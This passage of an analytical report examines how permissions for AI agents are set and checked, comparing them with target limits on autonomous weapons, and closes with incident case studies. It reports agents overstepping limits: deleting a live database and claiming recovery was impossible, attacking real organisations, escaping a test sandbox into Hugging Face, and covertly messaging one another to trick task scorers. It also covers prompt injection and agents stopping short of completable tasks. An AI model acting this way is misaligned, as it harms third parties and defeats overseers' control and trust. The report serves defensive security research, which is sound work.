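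PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), aims to authorise only the operations that the user's request implies, down to values such as account numbers, amounts and dates. If a user asks an agent to pay £80 to a particular account, the request doesn't cover paying £90 or paying anyone else. A request to "pay the bill in my inbox" is harder to authorise because it specifies neither the amount nor the account. PAuth treats the resulting payment as unauthorised until the user confirms it, unless the agent has looked up the details first and submitted a more precise task.

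The researchers built a test for this from AgentDojo, with 100 user tasks and 634 calls that depart from them. It includes vague and precise versions of tasks, so it can reveal both dangerous approvals and wrongful refusals. PAuth alerts the user whenever it forbids a call, so a mistaken refusal interrupts the user rather than making the task fail. However, an inattentive user could approve an attack.

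### A person who approves each request

Conseca, MiniScope and PAuth all leave some decisions to the user, as Progent does when a policy needs to expand. Users know what they meant by a request, which an administrator or model can only infer, but getting users' attention is difficult.

Zhu and colleagues describe how commercial products handled permissions in late 2025. Claude showed users every call to a custom tool, with its arguments. OpenAI's coding agent Codex prompted users only for riskier actions, such as using the network. Connectors for ChatGPT and Claude prompted users once, when they linked an account. People who built their own agents might see no prompts, and many gave the agent full access because working out narrower permissions was tedious.

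MiniScope stores users' earlier answers so that it can prompt them less often. A user can allow a scope once, for the session, or permanently. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on the kind of user. For someone who makes 20 requests a day, that is about 4 to 12 prompts a day.

Permanent approval means fewer prompts but leaves the agent with access it may never need again. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes this from granting permissions the task never required. A system can check every call correctly and still let unused permissions accumulate.

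Anthropic reports that people accept about 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent, Claude Code. People may be clicking without reading, but if most of the prompts were harmless, a careful user would also have accepted most of them.

Suppose a user sees 100 prompts, of which one is dangerous. A careful user might refuse the dangerous one and six others they don't want. A careless user might refuse seven at random. Both accept 93%, but the careless user has only a 7% chance of stopping the dangerous action. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how often people refuse the prompts they should refuse.

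The best results for Progent and Prompt Flow Integrity depend on people refusing dangerous requests. If real users accept nearly everything, both systems will protect them less well than reported.

Anthropic has also tried replacing some of these prompts with a classifier, in a feature called auto mode. In Anthropic's own test, the classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The sample is small, and the figure doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless work. Still, a user who accepted 93% of prompts at random would miss about 93% of such actions. A user who read every prompt might do better than the classifier, though perhaps not after reading dozens in a day.

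### An agent that limits itself

The remaining option is to give the agent fairly broad permissions and rely on it not to use more than it needs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of how this can fail without any attacker. A user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two rubbish files, two project files and a backup of login credentials. Three of the four coding agents given this task delete the backup. The user hasn't said to keep it, because users rarely list everything an agent should leave alone.

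Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how agents choose between tools with different amounts of power. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent could use the normal personnel form or write directly to the staff database. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six tools can complete the task. Because the ordinary tools are sufficient, an agent never has a good reason to begin with a more powerful one.

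The researchers made the ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and gave the agent five turns. They counted the choice of a tool t at step i as over-privileged if

there is a tool t′ in U(i) with p(t′) < p(t)

Here p is the tool's privilege level, and U(i) is the set of tools that could do the job and that the agent hasn't yet ruled out. In practice, this means the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

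Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made this much more common. GPT-5.2 began with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two. Models were generally most likely to pick tools that gave them administrator powers or skipped a safety check, and least likely to pick tools that affected more people or systems than necessary.

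Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably improve these choices. One such method reduced a measure of harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues had more success with training aimed directly at the choice of tools. After this training, Qwen3-8B still made over-privileged choices in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%, and its scores on general tests barely changed.

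In October 2026, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* reported tests of two methods that needed fewer resources, using the same 544 scenarios. One method added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 8/10". The other instructed the agent to follow least privilege and retry ordinary tools first. The table gives the results for three of the eight models. The first figure in each cell is the share of scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool at any point, and the second is the share it completed without one.

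| What the researchers added | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.2% / 18.8% | 16.0% / 50.9% | 7.9% / 11.9% |
| Labels | 73.0% / 21.5% | 9.7% / 52.4% | 5.9% / 14.7% |
| Instruction | 53.5% / 39.5% | 4.8% / 68.9% | 2.0% / 30.0% |
| Both | 39.3% / 51.1% | 2.4% / 65.8% | 3.3% / 20.0% |

The first figures are higher than the rates Yang and colleagues use because they include agents that turned to a powerful tool after trying all three ordinary ones. Those choices were also unnecessary, since each ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Labels alone mostly delayed Qwen3.5-397B's switches to powerful tools and raised DeepSeek-v3.2's overall use of them from 62.9% to 71.3%.

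Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, rarely used a powerful tool. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. This is safe, and sometimes a user would prefer it. But when one more attempt would have been enough, stopping leaves the task undone, much as a wrongful refusal would.

The labels' content mattered. Notes about a tool's response time, in the same format, didn't significantly reduce early switches for any model. In a smaller test on two models, the privilege labels kept most of their effect when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. Imperfect labels can therefore still help a company, but an agent may also follow a false label, so the labels have to come from a source an attacker can't edit.

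Choosing a tool from a short list is easier than deciding on permissions from scratch. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests models on the harder job with 120 command-line tasks. A model receives the task and a description of the computer, and must specify which files the agent may read, change or run. Human reviewers checked the correct permissions for each task. Programs test whether the agent can complete the task with the permissions the model chose and whether an attack can succeed, so a model can't score well by refusing or allowing everything.

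Many of the models in these studies are no longer the leading ones. Newer models may show more restraint, but they don't seem to have solved the problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites results from the FORTIS benchmark that show substantial over-privilege across ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

### What a fair test would measure

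These studies used different tasks, models and attacks, so their figures can't show whether an administrator, a model, a user or the agent itself should set permissions. Even the comparison between AgenTRIM and systems such as Progent and CaMeL relies on results from each system's own paper. A fair test would try every option on the same tasks with the same agent and measure attacks stopped, wrongful refusals, user effort and delay.

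The test should let attackers adapt, and should count attacks that software blocked separately from attacks that only produced an alert. Otherwise, a system that sends every difficult case to the user will look perfect.

Wrongful refusals are harder to count. Task completion is only a rough guide because an agent may find another route after a refusal, or fail for an unrelated reason. Some refusals are correct. In one experiment by Betser and colleagues, company rules required certain tools to run alongside a safety tool. When the safety tools were unavailable, AgenTRIM held back the other tools, while the unprotected agent broke the rules every time. The test therefore needs a list of the calls that each task requires.

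*Permission Denied* (2026) offers a way to measure how much an administrator's fixed limits hinder an agent. Its framework, Boundary-Bench, runs existing tests for coding agents with different degrees of restriction on network access, files or system privileges. It then compares the agent's success and costs with those of an unrestricted agent. The same method could be used to test permissions that a model writes.

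Measures of user effort should include both the number of prompts and how well people answer them. Researchers could mix some harmful requests into an ordinary day's work and record how many the users refuse, which the 93% figure for Claude Code doesn't measure.

Some systems delay an agent much more than others. MiniScope adds 1% to 7% to an agent's running time, not counting the time the user takes to answer. An agent protected by AgenTRIM takes about 1.85 times as long as an unprotected one and costs about twice as much. The delay hardly matters for an agent that works overnight, but someone waiting for a reply might switch the protection off.

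On the evidence so far, administrators are best placed to rule out whole kinds of action, because an attacker can't get an agent to use a credential it doesn't have. But the measurements of unused access suggest that administrators are bad at fitting permissions to single tasks. Language models can do this, but they make enough mistakes that a solver should set the permissions instead whenever the task can be written as a plan. Users should resolve real ambiguity, provided they see few enough prompts to read them. An agent's own restraint can reduce accidents, but a company shouldn't count on it against an attacker who may already be controlling the agent.

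Neither the administrator nor the user can decide everything alone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a user may ask for something the company forbids, and a company may connect an agent to tools that a particular user isn't allowed to use. For the purchasing agent, the company could ban payments, a solver could limit the session to reading contracts, fetching prices and sending email, and the manager could see a prompt only when the agent tries to email someone new.

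## Whether a permitted category stays safe between approval and action

An administrator, a solver or a user usually sets an agent's permissions before the agent acts, and circumstances can change in between. The ICRC has the same worry about autonomous weapons, so it would allow only targets whose legal status will probably stay the same from activation to strike. The equivalent test for tools is whether an action that a person would have accepted when approving a permission is still acceptable when the agent takes it.

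### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company has an agent that pays its invoices. On Monday, the finance manager allows the agent to pay any supplier on an approved list, up to £5,000 per payment. That day, the agent reads a £1,800 invoice from a printing firm on the list and schedules the payment for Thursday.

By Thursday, a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand. The printer may have delivered the wrong brochures, so the company no longer wants to pay. A fraudster posing as the printer may have persuaded someone in accounts to change the printer's bank details. In all these cases, the printer is still on the list and £1,800 is still below £5,000, so the permission check allows the payment. If the manager has removed the printer from the list, the check will stop the payment only if the software reads the list again on Thursday.

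Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for AI agents as a case where an agent reads the state of something in one step and relies on it in a later step, but an attacker or another process changes it in between. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combining three fixes reduced the share of runs with this flaw only from 12% to 8% on a set of 66 tasks. The review also cites work on ten open-source browser agents that found the problem common because a web page can change after an agent plans its next click.

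A payment can be bad even if nothing has changed since the agent was approved to make payments. In an example from *ToolFence* (2026), an agent has good reason to read a file and then call a payment tool, but an attacker's message supplies a different account number. The tool's name is the same as in an honest payment, and the approval didn't specify which account the agent could pay.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other 5, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, such as when someone rewrote a script after a user had approved it. The sample is small, but it suggests that vague approvals may cause at least as much trouble as changing circumstances. The ICRC's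 stability condition would help only when circumstances change.

### Four permissions compared

The table shows how four permissions for the invoice agent would fare, starting with the one whose harm depends least on context.

| Permission | What could change after approval | Who could change it | Whether anyone could undo the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one invoice folder | Someone could file a confidential document there, or an invoice could arrive with hidden instructions. | Staff who can add files, and suppliers who send invoices | Reading alters nothing, but nobody can recall information that the agent then passes on. |
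| Pay a listed supplier up to £5,000 | The bank details, whether the company still owes the money, and how much the agent has already paid | The supplier, colleagues, and a fraudster who deceives them | Sometimes. An honest supplier would refund a duplicate payment, but a fraudster would not. |
| Email anyone | What the agent knows, and who reads mail at the address | Anyone who can put text or data where the agent will read it | Rarely. The agent can send a correction, but the recipient keeps the first message. |
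| Run any command | The files, programs, passwords and network connections that decide what a command does | Anyone who can alter these, or put text where the agent will read it | Backups may restore deleted files, but they can't make leaked files secret again. |

Reading one folder comes closest to a "by nature" class because the permission allows so little, but much of its safety depends on other restrictions. If only finance staff can add files and the agent can't send anything out, a misfiled document does little damage. A calculator passes the test more easily, since adding two numbers is harmless whatever has happened since approval. Few tools that act on the world are like this. A payment service, for example, can move money for good or bad purposes, whereas a warship is built for war and its status follows mostly from that.

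A payment to a listed supplier is right only while the company owes the money and the account belongs to the supplier, just as a truck is a lawful target only while it serves a military use. Under Additional Protocol I, an object normally used by civilians is presumed civilian in cases of doubt. The ICRC adds that users of autonomous weapons may not classify objects as targets sweepingly or in advance, except, to some extent, for objects that are military by nature. The company could adopt a similar presumption by having its payment service refuse any payment unless the service can confirm that the invoice is unpaid and the bank details haven't changed.

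"Email anyone" and "run any command" are too broad to work as permitted categories. An agent allowed to email anyone could send a summary to a colleague or a competitor's contracts to a stranger. The closest equivalent for a weapon would be permission to strike vehicles.

The manager could make the payment permission much more stable by narrowing it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that a permission name the resource, the operation, limits on values, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass it on, and any approval it still needs. The manager might allow one payment of £1,800 to the printer for invoice 118, made before Friday to the account on file on Monday.

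However, this leaves the agent nothing to choose. The manager has approved a single payment, much as an officer selects one truck as the target for a guided missile. A company with 500 invoices a month would need 500 such approvals, even though it wanted an agent so that nobody would have to look at every invoice. Approving a category saves work because it leaves some details open, but those details can change between approval and action.

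Unlike a commander, the company can make some mistakes reversible. It could hold each payment for a day, or pay only through banks that can recall a transfer. It can then accept a less stable permission. Reversing payments may become harder, however. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 47 public packages of payment tools for agents in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, and found a trend towards cryptocurrency, where a payer has fewer ways to reverse a payment.

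### Limits that depend on earlier payments

A limit of £5,000 per payment doesn't limit total spending. An agent that makes 20 payments of £4,900 spends £98,000 without breaking the rule. The company could add a monthly budget, but then the same payment might be allowed on Monday and forbidden on Tuesday, depending on what the agent has spent in the meantime.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) discusses shared purchase limits of this kind. Suppose two agents share a budget of £10,000 and have already spent £7,000. Each wants to pay £2,500, and each checks the budget at the same moment. Both find that £7,000 + £2,500 is £9,500, which is within the limit. Both pay, and the total reaches £12,000. To prevent this, the payment service has to set money aside before it allows the payment. If *s* is the amount spent, *r* the amount set aside for payments in progress, and *B* the budget,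 it should allow a payment *a* only if

a ≤ 5,000 and s + r + a ≤ B

and it should add *a* to *r* in the same operation, so that no other agent can check the budget in between.

Limiting an agent's total spending is simple with one payment service but harder when the agent spends through several. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reviewed 89 sources and named limits on totals as one of the two main gaps in existing systems.

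### Checking the facts again at the moment of payment

A company doesn't have to rely on Monday's judgement. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service that carries out an action, such as the bank's payment system, should check the authorisation again at the last moment when it can still refuse. For the printer's invoice, it would require a justification that meets five conditions:

- The manager's approval is still in force and covers exactly this payment.
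- The facts behind the approval still hold, so the supplier hasn't revised the invoice.
- Any steps that had to come first have finished, such as confirming delivery.
- The payee, amount and operation in the request match the approval.
- Nobody has cancelled the job that produced the request.

Write *x* for the current state of affairs together with the exact payment requested, and *C* for the set of justifications on offer. The service may pay only if

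∃J ∈ C such that Valid(x, J)

which means that at least one justification *J* meets all five conditions by itself. It isn't enough for each condition to be met by some justification or other.

An invoice version of Santos-Grueiro's example shows why. The manager approves the printer's invoice at £1,800. The printer revises it to £2,400, and the manager approves the new version but then withdraws that approval. The approval of the old version is still in force. A poorly designed service might check separately whether any approval is in force and whether the current version was ever approved. The old approval would satisfy the first check and the withdrawn one the second, so the service would pay £2,400 even though no approval in force covers that sum.

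Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models, from the GPT, Fable, Sonnet, Qwen and Gemma families, would notice a lost approval without such a service. Every prompt stated the authorisation rule. When the models received timely notice of a change, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, and the other two avoided fewer. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they had a tool they could have used to discover the change. The models seem able to follow the rule, but they don't seem to check whether it applies.

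In another test, coding agents fixed a bug and then tried to publish the result to a live system after the owner had withdrawn approval. A service that checked only whether the code and its destination had changed let through all 12 attempts by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, while one that also checked the approval let through none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published instead to a test system, which their instructions allowed as a fallback. The extra check added less than a thousandth of a second on average.

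Checking again doesn't require asking the manager again. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests reusing an approval while its conditions hold. A company can also withdraw access when the need for it ends. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system that lets a coding agent open an extra file for one step of a job and removes the access when that step is finished. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies 695 incidents, includes cases where nobody withdrew a permission after the conditions for granting it changed.

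Neither measure can undo what an agent has already done. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when a user withdraws consent partway through a task, other agents may carry on as if it still applied, and recipients may already have stored the user's data. The last check therefore has to come before the agent sends anything.

The service also checks only the facts that somebody told it to check. If nobody listed "the company disputes the delivery" as a reason not to pay, the payment for the wrong brochures goes through. A commander has the same problem with an enemy's intentions, but the company is better placed because software can usually check a database instantly to see whether someone has paid an invoice. No database records whether the people in a truck are soldiers or refugees.

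### Why a tool's name is a poor guide

An administrator who sorts tools by name can learn something from "calculate VAT" or "pay supplier", but almost nothing from "command line". A command line can count the files in a folder, delete them or send them abroad, depending on the text the agent gives it. A browser's effects vary too, since one click might open the next page and another might close an account.

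Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that agents are relying more on general-purpose tools. These tools' share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% between November 2024 and February 2026. Of these downloads, 94% were of packages that let an agent change things as well as read them. The figures are only a rough guide to use, because they count installations. Stein argues that narrow tools are easier to govern, because a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has clear uses and risks, while a browser can download both a necessary file and malicious software.

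An administrator might let an agent use the command line but forbid dangerous commands. Some people have similarly proposed weapons that would hold fire when they detect a protected object such as an ambulance. Article 36 objects that such a weapon would recognise only certain protected things, whereas the law presumes that everything is civilian until there is evidence otherwise. A list of forbidden commands has the same fault, because it permits any dangerous command its author forgot to include.

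Replacing the general-purpose tool with narrower ones works better. The narrowest replacement is a fixed command that takes no input from the agent, such as "produce this month's payment report". An engineer can read and test it once, and an attacker's text can't alter it. But somebody has to write one for each job, and the agent can't do a job that nobody foresaw. A fixed command can also change after approval if somebody edits the script behind it. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, a website can guard against a similar change by having the browser confirm that a script from another site is the one the website's developer approved. The company could likewise have its software compare the payment script with the approved copy before each run.

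Typed arguments leave the agent some choice. The agent fills in a form with a supplier from a list, an invoice number and an amount, instead of writing a command. If the payment service looks up the bank account itself, an attacker gains nothing by hiding a different account number in an invoice, because the form has no field for it.

*Sapien* (2026) measured how much protection such limits add to a list of permitted tools. It used 212 attacks aimed at tools the user's task required, and assumed the attacker controlled the agent completely. A plain allowlist blocked 32.4% of the attacks, and limits on arguments and on the sequence of calls blocked 64.6%. Most of the remaining attacks used text the agent was free to write, such as the body of a message. Others exploited mistakes in the limits. One rule restricted which payment the agent could edit but not the new recipient, and another misspelled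 an argument's name, which left the real argument unrestricted.

Even a well-written form can lack a value when the task begins because the agent hasn't looked it up yet. The system in *Only What You've Signed up For* can block an action tool until an authorised source supplies the value. But if the system can't determine any authorised value for a field, it leaves that field unrestricted. A stricter design would refuse in that case, but it would fail at legitimate tasks more often.

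Read-only access keeps an agent from altering or deleting anything, but an agent that can only read invoices can't pay them. Reading can also do harm, because a request for a web page can carry data out. *Sapien* often left reading tools unrestricted because the user hadn't specified which pages the agent would need, so it couldn't stop an attack that only asked the agent to visit a certain address.

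Christodorescu and colleagues call it senseless to write rules about a browser agent's clicks and keystrokes. They describe a system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the messages the browser sends to a website. A message that orders a payment looks different from one that opens a page, whichever button the agent clicked. This approach keeps the browser's flexibility, but the website's developers have to explain what the messages mean.

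### Exact checks on loose categories

An autonomous weapon uses the same sensors to find targets and to apply its target-type limit. If its software mistakes a merchant ship for a warship, the limit doesn't catch the error, because the software has classed the ship as a permitted target. Article 36 adds that an unintended strike becomes more likely as the weapon meets more kinds of objects.

A weapon limited to enemy warships may misidentify one, but a permission check can avoid this problem. Software can tell exactly whether a payment exceeds £5,000, even if the agent has misread the invoice. However, the size of a payment is a poor guide to whether the company should make it, while a target's being an enemy warship is a good guide to whether a strike is lawful. A £5,000 limit would allow a £4,900 payment to a supplier whose bank details a fraudster has changed, and block a £5,100 payment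 that the company owes.

This contrast is weaker where the permission check uses a model, as in AgenTRIM and Claude Code's auto mode. Such a check is as fallible as a sensor and may be easier to defeat, because trying a new wording takes almost no effort.

Exact checks can also rest on a mistaken fact. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) describes an agent that needs booking details from an email from Bob. A hastily generated script may assume that the email it finds is from the right Bob, when an attacker with the same name wrote it. Every later check could then work correctly on the wrong details.

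Only some permission checks can therefore be exact. A company can check sums, account numbers and file names exactly, but not compliance with a rule such as "send only appropriate emails". Weapon designers have fewer exact checks available, because an enemy warship doesn't broadcast an identifier that a weapon could trust.

### What each system can do once it is running

A missile that misidentifies its target can destroy the wrong ship, but it can't empty a bank account or build another missile. Because its makers largely fixed its explosive charge, its range and the number of times it can strike, a target-type limit only has to control where that force is used.

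An allowlist of tools doesn't describe everything an agent can do if the agent has a code interpreter, because the agent can write programs for tasks it has no tool for. If the company withholds the email tool but allows code with network access, the agent can write a few lines that send an email. It might also ask an outside service, or another agent with wider permissions, to act for it.

Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new tool packages in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Most of these packages probably come from programmers who use coding agents, rather than from agents extending their own powers during a task. But Stein expects counting published tools to stop being useful if agents start building tools as they need them. An agent that has only narrow tools and can't run code is more like the missile, because its means are also fixed.

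A software update could give a missile that targets radars a new target profile, so that it targets trucks instead. Some future weapons might revise their own profiles as they learn. Article 36 accepts a change between uses if somebody has approved the new profile and the commander understands it. It opposes changes during use, because the weapon that strikes would differ from the one the commander judged. It also rejects the idea that a single legal review could approve in advance all the changes a weapon might make to itself. The ICRC considers that weapons whose functioning changes after activation would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and it has similar doubts about complex swarms.

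An update changes what the missile strikes, which could put people in trucks at risk, but the missile keeps the same explosive. States could mostly solve this problem by requiring that the software stay unchanged from the review to the strike. The same rule would do little to limit an agent with a code interpreter, because writing new programs is part of its normal work. A weapon that could call in other weapons would be more like such an agent.

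### Deceiving a sensor and redirecting an agent

An enemy can tow a decoy with the radar signature of a warship. A weapon that attacks the decoy has misidentified it, but is still attacking what its sensors report as a warship. Prompt injection changes the task itself. When an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice, the agent may try to pay the attacker instead of the company's creditors. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes this as outside text borrowing the user's authority. An inbox is a typical case, since the agent needs permission to read it and the attacker's message arrives through it.

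A fixed limit helps against both kinds of attack. A decoy can't make a weapon limited to warships strike something that looks nothing like a warship, and a hidden instruction can't give an agent a tool that the company has withheld. Within those limits, though, an attacker can do more with a redirected agent than with a deceived weapon, because the weapon can only strike, while the agent can use all its permitted tools, in any order, for a new purpose.

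A company can plan for this by assuming, as *Sapien* does, that the attacker controls the agent completely, and then listing what a fraudster could do with each set of permissions. If the invoice agent can pay only listed suppliers, to accounts that the payment service looks up, within a monthly budget, the fraudster could waste up to a month's budget on payments to the company's own suppliers. If the agent can run any command, nobody could list everything the fraudster could do.

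The distinction between deceiving a system and redirecting it isn't always clear. A forged invoice works like a decoy, because the agent is still trying to pay genuine debts but mistakes the forgery for one. An enemy who hacked a weapon's software could also redirect it by changing the target profile. But a hacker has to find a flaw, which engineers can then repair, whereas prompt injection arrives through the agent's ordinary input, some of which the agent has to act on to do its job.

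This difference would shrink if armies put language models in charge of weapons, as in the drone mission that Sahoo imagines. Text in an intercepted message might then redirect a weapon. Software outside the model would have to enforce the target-type limit, as Progent enforces an agent's permissions, but it would still need sensors to identify the target.

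## How the limits have held in use

Patriot batteries assigned to stop missiles shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. AI companies and a government institute have published accounts of agents that went beyond their tasks, mostly in 2025 and 2026.

These failures need different repairs. If a permission was wider than the task needed, the developer can narrow it. If a properly drawn permission still allowed harm, somebody has to supervise its use or be able to undo the damage. Testing before use can catch a boundary that someone set up wrongly, and a boundary that was in place but didn't hold needs another barrier behind it. Several cases involved more than one failure, so the table lists each case under the failure that seems to have mattered most.

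| What failed | Case | The limit | Harm that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The permission was wider than the task needed | Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | An agent that was building an app could also alter the live database. | The agent deleted live data, which the user later recovered. |
| The permission was wider than the task needed | UK cyber tests, July 2026 | Agents that needed to download tools had open internet access. | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Investigators found no resulting harm. |
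| Harm fell inside the permission | Anti-personnel mines laid within the rules of 1980 | The rules covered where and how armies laid mines, but not who could set them off. | Mines killed and injured civilians, sometimes long after a war. |
| The boundary was set up wrongly | Anthropic's cyber evaluations, from April 2026 | Test machines that should have been offline had internet access. | Claude models broke into three organisations. |
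| The boundary was set up wrongly | British Tornado, March 2003 | The target profile for one kind of missile was so broad that an aircraft fitted it. | Two crew members died. |
| The boundary was in place and did not hold | OpenAI's cyber evaluations, July 2026 | Agents got out of an isolated test environment. | Agents broke into Hugging Face and took private data and code. |
| The boundary was in place and did not hold | US F/A-18, April 2003 | Patriot crews were supposed to engage missiles but took an aircraft for one. | The pilot died. |

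### Agents with more access than they needed

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He told it not to alter any code, but it deleted a live database, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, admitted in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which holds the data a business is using. An agent that is still building an app needs only the development database, which is for testing.

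Apparently, only an instruction protected the live data. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating the development and live databases and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan. Once the databases are separate, the safety of the live data depends much less on whether an agent in development follows its instructions. The agent had told Lemkin that recovering his data was impossible, but he later wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduces, that the restoration had worked.

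The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents wide access when it ran a cyber security challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and staff had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

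Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, and later agents reused accounts and material left by an earlier one. The runs were therefore not independent, so the comparison between models is weak.

The agents used internet access that AISI had given them, and none broke out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from other systems. AISI could probably have run the test with less access, because it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into this kind too. One could argue instead that the permission was set correctly and the harm fell within it, since AISI wanted to test models under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

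AISI also says it accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that decision. A permission can become too wide without anyone changing it, because a more capable agent can do more with the same access. The ICRC's stability condition concerns changes in the target, but a change in an agent's model may matter just as much.

### Test machines that were online by mistake

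Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment.

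Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, at three organisations:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems.
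- In the last, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The prompt wrongly described the models as offline, which may have done more harm than leaving the subject out. A model told it is offline has a reason to treat every system it finds as part of the exercise, and the Claude models mostly did. Anthropic thinks a more accurate prompt might have changed their behaviour.

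Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That seems a fair account of the cause, since none of the three would have happened if the machines had really been offline. But the models' behaviour affected how much harm followed. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real and carried on, whereas the research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that newer models behave better.

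The fixes are fairly ordinary. Anthropic says it and its partner could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began and monitored the runs as they happened. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in of its own.

### How agents got out of OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models, running as agents, could exploit software flaws. It had disabled some of its usual safeguards. The agents had no direct internet access but could get software packages through an internal service. According to OpenAI, agents exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet, found credentials that other people had exposed there, and used them to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some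 internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's agents really were isolated, unlike Anthropic's, but the isolation failed. An overly broad permission also contributed. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for fetching packages, and in May they began using it to leave notes for one another, without exploiting any flaw. Parisel's least-autonomy method is designed to find this kind of contact, in which two agents can read and write the same files. OpenAI removed the credential from new runs in early July, but agents soon found another way to leave messages.

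In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about the software that scored their tasks, so that they could trick it into passing their work.

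Many of those tasks were probably impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. AISI also noticed that some of its prompts were misconfigured, which led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, although agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. This suggests another drawback of wrongful refusals. If permissions make a task impossible, a persistent agent may look for a way around them.

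OpenAI had chances to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to a copy of the package service, and OpenAI took that copy offline. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day through a different flaw. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

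Some of the limits worked. One agent obtained a temporary credential on a Hugging Face server that let it read only that server's details, and the system blocked its attempts to see more. Least privilege limited the damage after this break-in, though other agents got much further by other routes.

OpenAI concludes that least privilege matters as much as ever but that no single control should be assumed fully reliable, and it recommends several independent ones. Suppose two barriers each fail against 1% of attacks. Both fail against only 0.01% of attacks if their failures are independent, but against 1% if the same flaw opens both. OpenAI's package service was a poor barrier in this respect because the agents used it both to communicate and to get out.

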